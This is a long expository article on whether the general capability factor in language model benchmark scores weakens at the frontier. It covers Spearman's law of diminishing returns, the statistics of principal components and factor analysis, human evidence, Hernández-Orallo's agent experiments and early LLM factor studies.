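# Whether the general capability factor in language models weakens or strengthens at the frontier

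## What is a general factor, and how is it found in test scores?

A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for most of what a set of different tests have in common. Psychologists developed the idea to describe people. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test also tends to do better than average at arithmetic and puzzles. Language models show the same pattern across benchmarks, the standard tests used to evaluate them. Researchers now disagree about whether the pattern is weakening among frontier models, the most capable ones.

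The statistics go back to *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, by the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904). He compared the ranks of 22 preparatory school boys in four school subjects with their musical ability and how finely they could tell two tones apart. Every pair of measures correlated positively. (A correlation is 1 when two measures rise in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when one falls as the other rises.) The highest correlation was 0.83, between Classics and French. The lowest was 0.40, between music and telling tones apart, which seems odd at first because music correlated with Classics at 0.63.

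Spearman also noticed that when the measures are ordered as Classics, French, English, mathematics, tone discrimination and music, the correlations shrink almost without exception towards the bottom right corner of the table. A single shared quantity would produce this pattern. Suppose each test has a loading, a number for how strongly it is tied to that quantity. If nothing else connects the tests, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Any two rows of the table would then have a constant ratio. In Spearman's table, the French correlations are between 0.86 and 0.98 times the Classics correlations in the four remaining columns, which is fairly close to constant for a sample of 22 boys.

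To apply the method to AI, researchers replace people with models and tests with benchmarks. A set of benchmarks analysed together is called a battery, and it shows a positive manifold when all or nearly all of them correlate positively with one another. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a positive manifold in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Every correlation was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

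### From a table of scores to a first component

A general factor is estimated from a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Real tables have missing scores, because old models were never tested on the new benchmarks and developers stop reporting the old ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but scores were available for 42% of the cells, and the main five-benchmark analysis could include only 19 models.

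Benchmarks use different scales, so the analyst first standardises each benchmark's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A standardised score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the models in that table. The correlation between two benchmarks is then approximately the average product of their standardised scores. The correlations among K benchmarks form a K-by-K correlation matrix with ones down the diagonal.

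Principal component analysis combines the benchmark scores into weighted totals. It first finds the weights, with squares summing to one, that give the totals the greatest variance across models. The resulting weighted total is the first principal component, its weights are the first eigenvector, and its variance is the first eigenvalue, λ₁. The second component has the greatest variance among weighted totals uncorrelated with the first, and so on up to K components. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to K.

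The first-component share is λ₁ divided by K, the percentage of all the variance in the table that falls along the first component. The ratio of first to second eigenvalue, λ₁/λ₂, measures how far the leading dimension stands clear of the next one. Effective dimensionality uses all the eigenvalues at once:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_K²)

Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, explains the idea as the number of equal, uncorrelated dimensions that would give the same overall pattern of covariation. Four perfectly correlated tests have an effective dimensionality of 1, because only one eigenvalue is non-zero. Four tests in two pairs, perfectly correlated within each pair and uncorrelated between pairs, have an effective dimensionality of 2. Four uncorrelated tests have an effective dimensionality of 4. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared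 entries of the correlation matrix, so the formula reduces to K / (1 + (K − 1)m), where K is the number of tests and m is the average squared correlation between different tests. For a given number of tests, effective dimensionality therefore measures only how large the correlations are on average, not which tests correlate with each other.

Applying this procedure to Spearman's table of six measures gives a first eigenvalue of about 4.1, or a first-component share of 68%, and an effective dimensionality of about 2.0. Krakauer gives 40 to 60% as the typical first-component share in people.

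Papers report loadings on two different scales. Krakauer lists eigenvector weights, which run from 0.44 to 0.46 in the five-benchmark battery. They look small only because their squares must sum to one, so five equal weights would each be 0.447. Multiplying the weights by the square root of the first eigenvalue (4.50 here) gives the correlation between each benchmark and the component, which is around 0.95. The loadings in Ilić and Gignac, which average 0.81, are already correlations.

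### Four tests that all correlate equally

If every pair of four tests has the same positive correlation, r, the best weights are equal and the first eigenvalue is 1 + 3r. The 1 is a test's correlation with itself, and the 3r is the sum of its correlations with the other three tests. The four eigenvalues add up to 4, and the remaining 3 − 3r is split equally among the other three components, so each has an eigenvalue of 1 − r.

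| r | First eigenvalue | Each other eigenvalue | First-component share | Ratio of first to second | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 92.5% | 37 | 1.17 |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 77.5% | 10.3 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 5 | 2.29 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 4 |

The ratio is the most sensitive of these measures. When r drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the ratio falls by almost three quarters, while the share falls by 15 percentage points. The ratio's denominator is very small, so the ratio can fall sharply when the other measures change only modestly.

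The first eigenvalue's share of the variance does not show how the correlations are distributed among the tests. Suppose two of the four tests are in mathematics and two are in coding, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair and 0.3 across the pairs. The first eigenvalue is again 2.5 and the share 62.5%, the same as when all pairs correlate at 0.5, but the second eigenvalue is now 1.3 instead of 0.5. It is larger because the mathematics tests share something beyond what all four tests share, and so do the coding tests. Psychometricians call such a narrower dimension a group factor. A falling share can therefore mean that every correlation has weakened a little, or that the tests have split into groups whose internal correlations are as strong as before. Effective dimensionality does not distinguish these explanations either. It is 2.29 in the evenly correlated case and 2.01 in the split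 case, even though the split case has a clear second dimension. This is why Del Giudice warns against reading effective dimensionality as a count of underlying dimensions.

The number of tests also affects both measures. Four tests that all correlate at 0.5 have a first-component share of 62.5% and an effective dimensionality of 2.29, while twelve such tests have a share of 54% and an effective dimensionality of 3.2. This difference arises without any change in the test-takers, so a comparison between groups must use the same tests for both.

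### Components, factors and two kinds of percentage

Principal component analysis combines the scores into weighted sums. It uses all their variance, including variance specific to one test, which may reflect a skill only that test measures or measurement error. Factor analysis models each score as the sum of a common part, which comes from one or more unobserved factors, and a unique part that no other test shares. It uses the factors to explain only the correlations between tests. Revelle (2012), in *Constructs, Components, and Factor Models*, therefore classifies components as observed-variable models and factors as latent-variable models.

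The two methods give different percentages on the same data, all of them correct. In the four-test example with r = 0.5, a single factor with a loading of 0.71 on each test reproduces every correlation, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so the factor explains 50% of total variance. The first component explains 62.5% because it also includes some of the unique variance. The factor explains 100% of common variance, the variance that the tests share, because none is left for another factor to explain.

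Published work mixes these measures. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations of frontier models on 12 benchmarks as of July 2026, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning or effort setting. The first principal component holds 79.4% of total variance. Zhu also extracted three factors, with squared loadings that sum to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor holds 74.5% of common variance. As Zhu notes, if only one factor had been extracted, its share of common variance would have been 100% by construction. Dividing 7.79 by the number of benchmarks gives the first factor's share of total variance, which is 65%. Ilić and Gignac calculated their figure of 65.6% in the same way. Comparing their figure with Zhu's 79.4% therefore can't show that the general factor has grown, because theirs describes a factor and the 79.4% describes a principal component.

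Ilić and Gignac also report omega hierarchical, the proportion of the variance in test-takers' total scores that the general factor accounts for. It equals the squared sum of the general-factor loadings divided by the variance of the total score. For four tests that all correlate with each other at 0.5, it is 8 / 10, or 0.80. Ilić and Gignac found 0.94 for language models, while values in studies of people are usually in the middle to high 0.80s. Omega hierarchical measures how well a single overall score reflects where models stand on the general factor. But it rises as tests are added. With twelve tests correlated at 0.5, it is 0.92, even though the first-component share is lower than with four. A high omega therefore does not show that the individual correlations are high.

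### Deciding how many dimensions are real

Any table of scores produces as many components as it has columns, and most of them are noise. The oldest rule of thumb for deciding which to keep, the Kaiser rule, retains those with eigenvalues above 1, on the reasoning that a component should explain more variance than a single test does. But chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1, and pushes them further when there are fewer test-takers.

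Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold with one that suits the sample. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one, or shuffles each real column separately to remove any link between columns, and records the eigenvalues each time. The analyst keeps a factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. For Zhu's 96 configurations, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 against a threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91 against a threshold of 1.57, so both rules keep one factor.

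The Kaiser rule and parallel analysis can disagree in small samples. Krakauer had scores for nine models on six benchmarks, and the second eigenvalue was 1.49. The Kaiser rule would keep the second factor because its eigenvalue is above 1, but parallel analysis rejects it because the 95th percentile for shuffled data was 1.92.

Krakauer's shuffles also show that a large first-component share can mean little when there are few models. With eight models and four benchmarks, the 95th percentile for the first eigenvalue was 2.44, a share of 61%, so unrelated columns would exceed that share one time in twenty. The threshold for the second eigenvalue in the same sample was 1.48, so the split between mathematics and coding in the example above, with a second eigenvalue of 1.3, would fail the test even though it is real. If parallel analysis keeps one factor in a handful of models, there could therefore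 still be more than one.

The rule also doesn't guarantee that a one-factor model describes the data well. Parallel analysis of Ilić and Gignac's 591 language models pointed to a single dimension, but a one-factor model fitted badly. Their final statistical model has a general factor for all 12 tests, a weaker group factor for knowledge and reading, and some extra links between pairs of near-identical tests.

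### Models are not a sample of people

Psychologists who test a few hundred people can usually treat them as independent draws from a population. A set of language models differs from such a sample in at least three ways.

Language models often descend from one another, because developers fine-tune existing models, merge them and release the results under new names. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 entries on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and cut them to 591 by removing near-duplicates, which they identified partly by similar names. (Looser cuts that left 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results.) Zhu's 96 configurations come from 89 distinct models. Related models provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated ones. Since the random tables in parallel analysis have fully independent rows, its threshold is probably somewhat too low. Developers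 also build each model to improve on its predecessors, so in a table that spans several years, early models score poorly on all the tests and later ones score well. Krakauer points out that this inflates the correlations.

Models also share training data, and Krakauer raises the possibility that this overlap in internet text, rather than a common mechanism, produces the positive correlations. But text that affects every model equally cannot create a correlation, because correlations come only from differences between models. The shared text could produce correlations if models differ in how much of it they absorb, or in how well their developers cleaned it, and these differences raise or lower scores on all benchmarks together.

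Finally, developers build models to score well on known tests. Students also prepare for exams, but nobody redesigns the students each year to improve their scores. Designing models for tests could strengthen or weaken the general factor. A company that works on all the well-known benchmarks at once will raise its scores together and strengthen the correlations between them, while one that concentrates on coding will weaken the correlations between coding and other scores.

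### A factor describes differences between test-takers

If every model in a table gained 20 points on every benchmark, the standardised scores would stay the same, and so would the correlations, the eigenvalues and the general factor. An ability that all the models have to exactly the same degree also has no effect on the analysis. The general factor therefore belongs to a set of models rather than to any single one. Each model has a position on it relative to the others, and a different set of models could give a different factor.

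This makes it risky to treat the factor as something real inside the model. Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical regularity that the first component captures, from psychological g, a supposed single capacity that causes the tests to correlate. Spearman leaned towards psychological g. In the summary of the 1904 paper, he asserted that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". The words in brackets allow for more than one function, and he explicitly put off the question of what the function was. Factor analysis does not establish whether such a capacity exists. As Del Giudice notes, the method assumes that unobserved variables determine the correlations, and a good fit shows only that the data are compatible with that assumption. Other theories explain the same positive manifold with many separate abilities that overlap or strengthen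 one another.

The general factor is weaker at the frontier if scores on the same battery correlate less on the whole within a group of stronger models than within a group of weaker ones, so that the first-component share falls and effective dimensionality rises. In the four-test example, the correlation between tests might fall from r = 0.9 in the weaker group to r = 0.5 in the stronger group. A score on one test would then predict 81% of the variance in a score on another among the weaker models and 25% among the stronger ones. Every model in the stronger group could still outscore every model in the weaker group on all four tests.

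The claim that the general factor weakens in people as ability rises is called Spearman's law of diminishing returns. In the 1904 paper, Spearman also gave a reason for caution. University students are selected for high ability, so they resemble one another more than schoolchildren do, and this alone should make the correlations between their scores somewhat lower.

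## Do abilities come apart among the most able people and earlier AI agents?

In 1927, Spearman compared two groups of children on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.47 among 78 children of normal ability and 0.78 among 22 children he called "defective", the term then used for children with intellectual disabilities. If every pair of tests had correlated at the average, the first-component share would have been about 51% in the normal group and 80% in the low-ability group, and the effective dimensionality would have been about 3.5 and 1.6, respectively.

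Spearman concluded that the general factor matters least for the people who have most of it. He compared it to the fuel of a steam engine, where doubling the coal doesn't double the speed, and to the economic law of diminishing returns. On this view, two able people with different amounts of general ability get almost the same benefit from it on every test, so most of the difference between their scores comes from abilities specific to each test, which don't correlate with one another. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, point out that Spearman put the idea forward hesitantly and gave only the analogy, not an explanation. Later researchers called it a law and named it after him.

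The comparison was between children of low and normal ability. It had no separate group of exceptionally able children, who would be the closest human counterpart of frontier models.

### How a weak central process could tie abilities together

Detterman and Daniel drew new attention to the idea in 1989. They found that tests correlated more strongly among people with intellectual disabilities than among college students, and more strongly among low-IQ than high-IQ high school students. They also divided each of the standardisation samples for two Wechsler intelligence tests (the people whose scores set the tests' norms) into five groups by ability. Tucker-Drob (2009), in *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span*, gives the average correlation between subtests as about 0.7 in the lowest groups, with IQs below 78, and about 0.4 in the highest, with IQs above 122. IQ scores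 have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 in the general population.

The correlations before statistical correction are lower. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, quote them for groups that Detterman and Daniel formed by scores on a single subtest:

| Ability group | Children's test | Adults' test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.29 | 0.37 |
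| Middle | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Highest | 0.22 | 0.26 |

Nearly two thirds of the fall in each column comes between the lowest group and the next. The correlations don't fall at all between the fourth group and the highest. The general factor weakens a great deal as ability rises from very low to below average and then hardly changes among the most able.

Detterman and Daniel explained the pattern by a deficit in central processes, the mental operations that many tasks need. A deficit in one of these processes limits every task that depends on it, and the person's abilities "tend to operate at the same uniform level". In people without such a deficit, differences come mainly from peripheral processes, each of which matters for only a few tasks.

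A simple model shows why this would change the correlations. Suppose a person's score on each test is the lower of two numbers, one for a central process that all the tests use and one for an ability specific to that test. Someone with specific abilities of 5, 8 and 6 scores 3 on all three tests if their central process is 3, and 4 on all three if it is 4. In a group of people whose scores are all limited by the central process, the tests correlate perfectly. With a central process of 9, the same person would score 5, 8 and 6. In a group of people with a central process that high, the tests correlate only as much as the specific abilities do. Once the central process is good enough for the tests, improving it further changes nothing. This fits the table, where the correlations drop steeply at first and then level off.

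*Are correlations between cognitive abilities highest in low-IQ groups during childhood?* (Facon, 2004) describes two other versions of the general limit. Mike Anderson attributed the limit to the speed of a basic processing mechanism, which constrains separate verbal and spatial processors when it is slow. Arthur Jensen compared general ability to money, which poor people have to spend on necessities while rich people can spread it over many investments. All these accounts predict weaker correlations at higher ability, so finding them can't show which account is right.

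### How large is the effect in people?

Reviews of the literature support Spearman's claim on average. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a hundred years. As ability rose, tests correlated less with each other on average and had lower loadings on the general factor. The effect stayed almost constant over the century. According to Arden and Plomin, an earlier review by Hartmann and Nyborg listed over a hundred studies, which on balance showed that the general factor accounts for more variance in groups of lower ability.

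The size of the effect varies widely between studies. The following results, all from Tucker-Drob's survey, show how many more percentage points of test variance the leading dimension explained in the low-ability group than in the high-ability group. Deary and colleagues (1996) used the first principal component as the leading dimension, and the other studies used a common factor.

| Study | Sample | Extra variance explained in the low-ability group |
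|---|---|---|
| Deary and colleagues (1996) | 10,500 schoolchildren aged 14 to 17 | about 2 points |
| Abad and colleagues (2003) | 3,430 university applicants | about 2 points |
| Abad and colleagues (2003) | 823 Spanish adults aged 20 to 54 | about 12 points |
| Kane and colleagues (2006) | 6,359 people aged 2 to 95 | 23 points (52% against 29%) |
| Reynolds and Keith (2007) | 2,375 people aged 6 to 18 | about 10 points |

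In a battery of ten tests, a 2-point difference in the first component's share of variance corresponds to a difference of only about 0.02 in the average correlation between tests. Deary and colleagues devised a way to choose low and high groups whose scores are similarly spread out. Abad and colleagues and Kane and colleagues used the same method, so it can't explain why one gap is 2 points and another is 23. The kind of people in the sample may matter more, since Abad and colleagues found a much smaller gap among university applicants, a selected group, than among adults from the general population.

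Tucker-Drob analysed the scores of a nationally representative sample of 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101 with a nonlinear factor model, which lets the strength of the link between a test and the general factor change gradually with ability. He used this model instead of splitting people into groups because the choice of cutoff can affect the result. The results consistently supported weaker links at higher ability.

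*Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) applied a similar model to 17,979 US children, who took tests up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. The model gave 34 estimates of how a test's link to the general factor changes with ability, one for each test on each occasion. Of these, 26 were negative, as Spearman's law predicts, two were positive, and six could not be distinguished from zero. The negative estimates were between −0.04 and −0.16, compared with ordinary loadings on the general factor of 0.44 to 0.89. The card-sorting task, which measures cognitive flexibility, gave a negative estimate every time, but reading gave no clear effect from third grade onwards.

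Several large studies found little or no evidence for the law. Arden and Plomin list Hartmann and Teasdale (2004) among the studies that went against it. That study had two samples of more than 25,000 Danish military draftees each, so a shortage of data is not a plausible reason for its result. In *Spearman's law of diminishing returns in normative samples*, Saklofske, Yang and colleagues did not find the effect in the standardisation data of newer Wechsler tests for children and adults from several countries. This is a problem for the law because Detterman and Daniel's evidence came from earlier versions of the same tests.

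Facon used scores from 574 French children aged 4 to 9 on seven subtests. He split the children into a low and a high group by each subtest and compared the correlations among the other six. In six of the seven comparisons, the correlations did not differ significantly between the groups. When he split the children by a test of forming concepts, for example, the average correlation was 0.302 in the low group and 0.299 in the high group. The one significant difference came from a single unusual correlation, and the average correlation in that comparison was slightly higher in the high group (0.410) than in the low group (0.388).

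Facon suggested that the effect might appear only later in childhood. He pointed to figures from Jensen (2003), who had divided Americans by age and by whether their IQ was above 100. At ages 6 to 11, the average correlation was 0.21 in the lower half and 0.15 in the upper half. At ages 25 to 54, it was 0.43 in the lower half and 0.18 in the upper. But Tucker-Drob, whose sample spanned almost the whole of life, found little evidence that the effect changes with age, and Bardach and colleagues found it in children as young as those Facon studied.

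Arden and Plomin's results show how a real but small effect could produce this mixed record. They tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10 and split each pair between two samples. The samples are not independent, because twins share genes and homes. The first-component share was higher in the low-ability group in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.7 points. The difference was statistically significant only at age 7, where the groups were largest, with over 2,300 children in each. A gap of this size would be easy to miss in a sample of a few hundred people.

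### Do the tests themselves produce the effect?

Fogarty and Stankov argued that Spearman's law depends on giving able people tests that are too easy for them. In their weightlifting example, extra energy helps a weak person a lot with a moderately heavy weight but hardly helps a strong person, as in Spearman's analogy. With a very heavy weight, the extra energy is still not enough for the weak person, but it lets a strong person who could almost lift the weight succeed. A test can rank people reliably only if some of them fail and others succeed, and when it can't rank them, it correlates less with other tests.

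Their first study tested this with 45 boys of about 15 at a private school in Toowoomba, Australia. 25 had aptitude scores equivalent to an IQ above 112, and 20 had scores equivalent to an IQ below 88. All the boys took the same four tests: finding shapes hidden in a figure, noticing which note of a melody had changed, naming a letter that had replaced another, and reporting the new order of three tones. They then took the tests two at once. These "competing tasks" were meant to challenge the more able boys.

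The correlation between the two competing tasks was 0.44 in the high-ability group and −0.02 in the low-ability group. When Fogarty and Stankov analysed the two task scores together with the boys' general aptitude scores, the first-component share was 67% in the high group and 37% in the low group. The minimum possible share with three measures is 33%. When the boys took the same tests one at a time, the shares were 58% in the high group and 39% in the low group. The spread of scores was similar in both groups, so range restriction does not explain the difference.

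The reversal is based on very few boys, though. A one-sided test of the difference between 0.44 and −0.02 was barely significant, and a comparison of the full correlation tables was not significant (p = 0.16). Neither comparison was significant for the single tests.

The second study used four tests of perceptual speed, such as checking whether two numbers are the same. Nearly everyone can do these tasks, but people differ in how quickly they finish, so the tests measure differences among able people about as well as among less able people. Fogarty and Stankov selected the 28 people with the highest general ability and the 29 with the lowest from 179 adults, mostly first-year psychology students. The first eigenvalues were 2.42 and 2.34, or about 60% and 58% of the total variance, and the two groups' correlation tables did not differ significantly.

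The low-ability group in that study had roughly average IQs, from about 92 to 103, and probably nobody in either study had an IQ below 80. Fogarty and Stankov acknowledged that the law's most convincing evidence comes from people below about 78. Their results therefore don't contradict the steep fall at the bottom of Detterman and Daniel's table, but they count against assuming that the fall continues higher up regardless of how difficult the tests are.

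Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, showed that the methods behind most of the evidence for the law can easily produce a false appearance of the effect, or of its reverse. These "traditional" methods, as they call them, include splitting people by ability and comparing the average correlations in each group. A test with a low ceiling, for instance, squeezes the best scores together and so weakens correlations in the high-ability group. Jensen (1998) had already pointed out that the more able groups in these studies usually varied less in ability than the less able ones, and this range restriction alone would lower their correlations.

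Better methods reduce these problems but don't remove them. In *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, Korneev, Krichevets, Sugonyaev and colleagues (2021) simulated test scores with and without the SLODR effect (Spearman's law of diminishing returns), using correlations and a slight skew similar to those in real data. The form of factor analysis they tried could not clearly tell the two kinds of data apart. They concluded that when an effect is too subtle to detect without a large sample, small changes in a test's scale can hide a real effect or create a false one.

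This weakens the evidence from the small differences, such as the 2-point gaps and Bardach and colleagues' estimates. The samples are large, but that only reduces random error and doesn't correct a distorted scale. The wide gap between people with intellectual disabilities and everyone else is harder to dismiss, but it is the least relevant to the most able people.

### Twenty-three programs play 245 video game levels

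José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, studied this question in artificial agents before large language models existed in their present form. Part of the appeal was that a researcher can freely choose both the agents and the tasks, which is impossible with people. He first tested very simple programs in an artificial world. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) then added results from a real competition.

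The competition was the 2015 General Video Game AI contest, which was designed to reward programs that could play many different games. The programs, called controllers, had not seen the games before, but they could look ahead by trying out sequences of moves in a simulator. Hernández-Orallo used data from 23 controllers on 49 games with five levels each. Each controller attempted every level five times, for a total of 28,175 attempts. He treated each of the 245 levels as a separate task and scored each controller by the proportion of its five attempts that it won.

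Controllers that did well on one task were only slightly more likely to do well on another. The average correlation between tasks was 0.106, compared with 0.73 for Ilić and Gignac's language models, and 58% of the 29,890 pairs of tasks correlated positively. A single factor explained 22% of the variance in the game scores. Different algorithms suited different games, and the controllers that won most often were not general game players.

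To look for Spearman's law, Hernández-Orallo ranked the controllers from weakest to strongest by average score and calculated the correlations within overlapping windows of the ranking. The windows of 20 covered controllers 1 to 20, 2 to 21, 3 to 22 and 4 to 23. He also used windows of 17, 14, 11, 8 and 5. Spearman's law predicts that the average correlation falls from the weak end to the strong end, giving a negative slope.

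To answer the objection about test difficulty, he then restricted the tasks as well, giving easier tasks to weaker controllers and harder ones to stronger controllers. This design goes further than Fogarty and Stankov's, in which both groups took the same tests, although he describes them as having given harder problems to their more able group. He first measured difficulty by each game's level number, but this was useless because its correlation with the controllers' average performance was only −0.03. He then measured difficulty by how often the controllers failed.

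The slopes he obtained, with their 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Controllers in each window | All tasks | Tasks matched by level number | Tasks matched by failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.07 ± 0.07 | +0.05 ± 0.13 | +0.15 ± 0.03 |
| 17 | −0.03 ± 0.05 | −0.05 ± 0.04 | −0.02 ± 0.08 |
| 14 | −0.04 ± 0.03 | −0.06 ± 0.03 | −0.01 ± 0.06 |
| 11 | −0.03 ± 0.02 | −0.06 ± 0.02 | +0.06 ± 0.04 |
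| 8 | −0.01 ± 0.01 | −0.02 ± 0.01 | +0.05 ± 0.06 |
| 5 | +0.01 ± 0.01 | +0.01 ± 0.02 | +0.06 ± 0.11 |

Hernández-Orallo concluded that there was no sign of diminishing returns, although several intervals in the first two columns of the table lie wholly below zero, the direction Spearman's law predicts. But neighbouring windows contain almost the same controllers, so their results are far from independent and the intervals are probably too narrow. When he used all the tasks, the spread of ability within each window also explained most of the pattern, as expected from Jensen's criticism.

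The last column suggests the opposite trend. Two of its slopes are clearly positive, and the five best controllers had an average correlation of about 0.13 on the 53 hardest tasks, one of the highest values for any group. But ability also varied more among the stronger controllers in this analysis, and greater variation by itself tends to raise correlations. The failure rates used to measure difficulty also came from the same 23 controllers' scores, so they were not independent of the results they were meant to explain. Still, the choice of tasks can clearly change the sign of the trend even when the controllers stay the same.

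### Random programs in a row of cells

The artificial world had appeared earlier in *Is Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns (SLODR) Meaningful for Artificial Agents?* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016). It is an elementary cellular automaton, made up of 21 cells joined in a ring, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, each of which served as one task.

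An agent occupies one cell and sees the cells on either side. At each step it can move left, move right or stay, and it can leave its cell as it is, flip it, or set it to 0 or 1. Its reward is higher when there are more 1s around it, and the nearest cells count most. Some rules keep erasing the 1s the agent writes, while others spread them. Hernández-Orallo generated 400 agents at random, each a short program of up to 20 instructions, and ran every agent on all 256 rules. Nobody designed the agents or the tasks to produce a particular result.

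The average correlation between tasks was 0.146 when every run started from the same row of alternating 0s and 1s. In the 2019 version, which used random starting rows, it was 0.125, and about 91% of the correlations were positive. Random programs show something like a general ability because of how they are rewarded. A program that often writes 1s will do fairly well under most rules, and one that writes 0s will do badly. The correlations were higher among the best and worst agents than among those in the middle, but the spread of ability was also greater at both ends and followed almost exactly the same curve.

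Hernández-Orallo therefore reversed the reward for half the tasks, so that agents on those tasks gained from having 0s around them. He also let the agents see whether their last reward had been high, because otherwise every agent would have got the same average score across the mirrored tasks. With 256 new agents, the average correlation fell to 0.004, and a single factor explained 1% of the variance instead of 16%. Almost all of the earlier positive correlation had come from one habit that the scoring favoured. Tasks can thus correlate positively because they reward the same narrow behaviour, even if the agents have no broad ability.

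He then matched tasks to agents by difficulty again, using a measure that did not depend on how often those agents failed. A task's difficulty was the length of the shortest program that scored among the best 10% on it, which he estimated by trying 400 random programs on each task. The average correlation rose slightly with ability, by about 0.01 across the ranking, and differences in the spread of ability did not explain the rise. But all the correlations were so close to zero that the agents showed almost no general factor.

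### The law of augmenting returns

Hernández-Orallo used this slight rise to propose the opposite of Spearman's law, which he called the universal law of augmenting returns. It holds that the more able a population of agents is, the stronger the positive correlations between its scores on different tasks, provided that the tasks are difficult enough to separate the agents. Easy tasks could make even strongly correlated abilities look uncorrelated.

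His argument for the hypothesis was mainly conceptual. An agent with hardly any ability succeeds on a few tasks by luck or a special trick, so there is little reason for its successes on different tasks to correlate. If AI developers gradually build agents with more general abilities, those abilities should start to help on many tasks at once, and the correlations should grow. He saw no reason for this growth to stop in machines. It may stop in human tests because people have to write the questions, and it is hard to write questions that are extremely difficult for the most able people.

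Someone who accepts Detterman's account could reply that general ability might grow without limit and still stop explaining differences between agents. In the model with a central process and specific abilities, correlations fall once every agent's central process is good enough for the tasks. Harder tasks would make differences in the central process matter again only if they demanded more of it, and some tasks may be hard for other reasons. Hernández-Orallo himself gives the example of a number puzzle built on the Fibonacci sequence, which may mainly test whether someone already knows the sequence. A battery of hard but specialised problems could therefore produce weak correlations among strong agents even if the law of augmenting returns held for problems that depend on general reasoning.

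Hernández-Orallo also worried that if Spearman's law held for AI, systems would in a way become less general as they improved. This doesn't follow for an individual system, since the correlations describe only differences between agents. By his definition, an agent that succeeds at everything is completely general, however weakly scores on different tasks correlate across its group.

In a 2016 paper, Hernández-Orallo described the pattern in the artificial world as exactly the reverse of Spearman's law, though he warned against generalising from one experiment. In a 2019 paper that added the video game results, he concluded that Spearman's law did not appear in either setting and that the data did not clearly support the reverse.

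The main difficulty was that the agents were too weak. Hernández-Orallo acknowledged that if general ability stops mattering only once agents have plenty of it, random programs of 20 instructions could never show the effect. The controllers were far more capable, but there were only 23 of them, and their average correlation was 0.106, so any general factor was already too weak to decline much. A proper test needed a large population of agents with a wide range of ability and strong positive correlations across tasks. He also recommended that annual competitions keep some of the same tasks in each edition, so that researchers could compare the correlations over time.

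## How strong is the general factor in language models?

Language models supplied the population that Hernández-Orallo's experiments lacked. By 2023 developers had released more than a thousand of them, from tiny models that score little better than chance to commercial systems, and public leaderboards listed their scores on shared benchmarks. Studies of these scores have consistently found mostly positive and often strong correlations between benchmarks. Estimates of how many dimensions the scores have range from one to eight, but much of this variation comes from differences in the studies' methods.

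### The first studies, in 2023 and 2024

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from the HELM test suite. The models were GPT-3 and its contemporaries, released between 2020 and January 2023. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which weighs how well a solution fits against how many factors it needs. This gave three factors, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance.

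Burnell and colleagues named the factors comprehension (such as answering questions about a passage), reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Models' scores on language modelling sometimes diverged from their scores on the other two. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX were among the best models at predicting text but were mediocre at comprehension and reasoning. OpenAI's smallest models trained to follow instructions were by far the worst at predicting text.

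With only 29 models, the three-factor solution fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a standard index of fit where the usual minimum is 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, put the tasks into nearly the same three groups, so the grouping is probably more trustworthy than the percentages.

The three factors correlate with each other, so there could still be a general factor behind them. Comprehension correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlate at 0.22. If a single general factor produced these correlations, each would be the product of two loadings, which gives loadings of about 1.0 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. Comprehension would then be almost the same thing as the general factor. But the confidence interval for the 0.22 correlation includes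 zero, so these loadings are only a rough guide.

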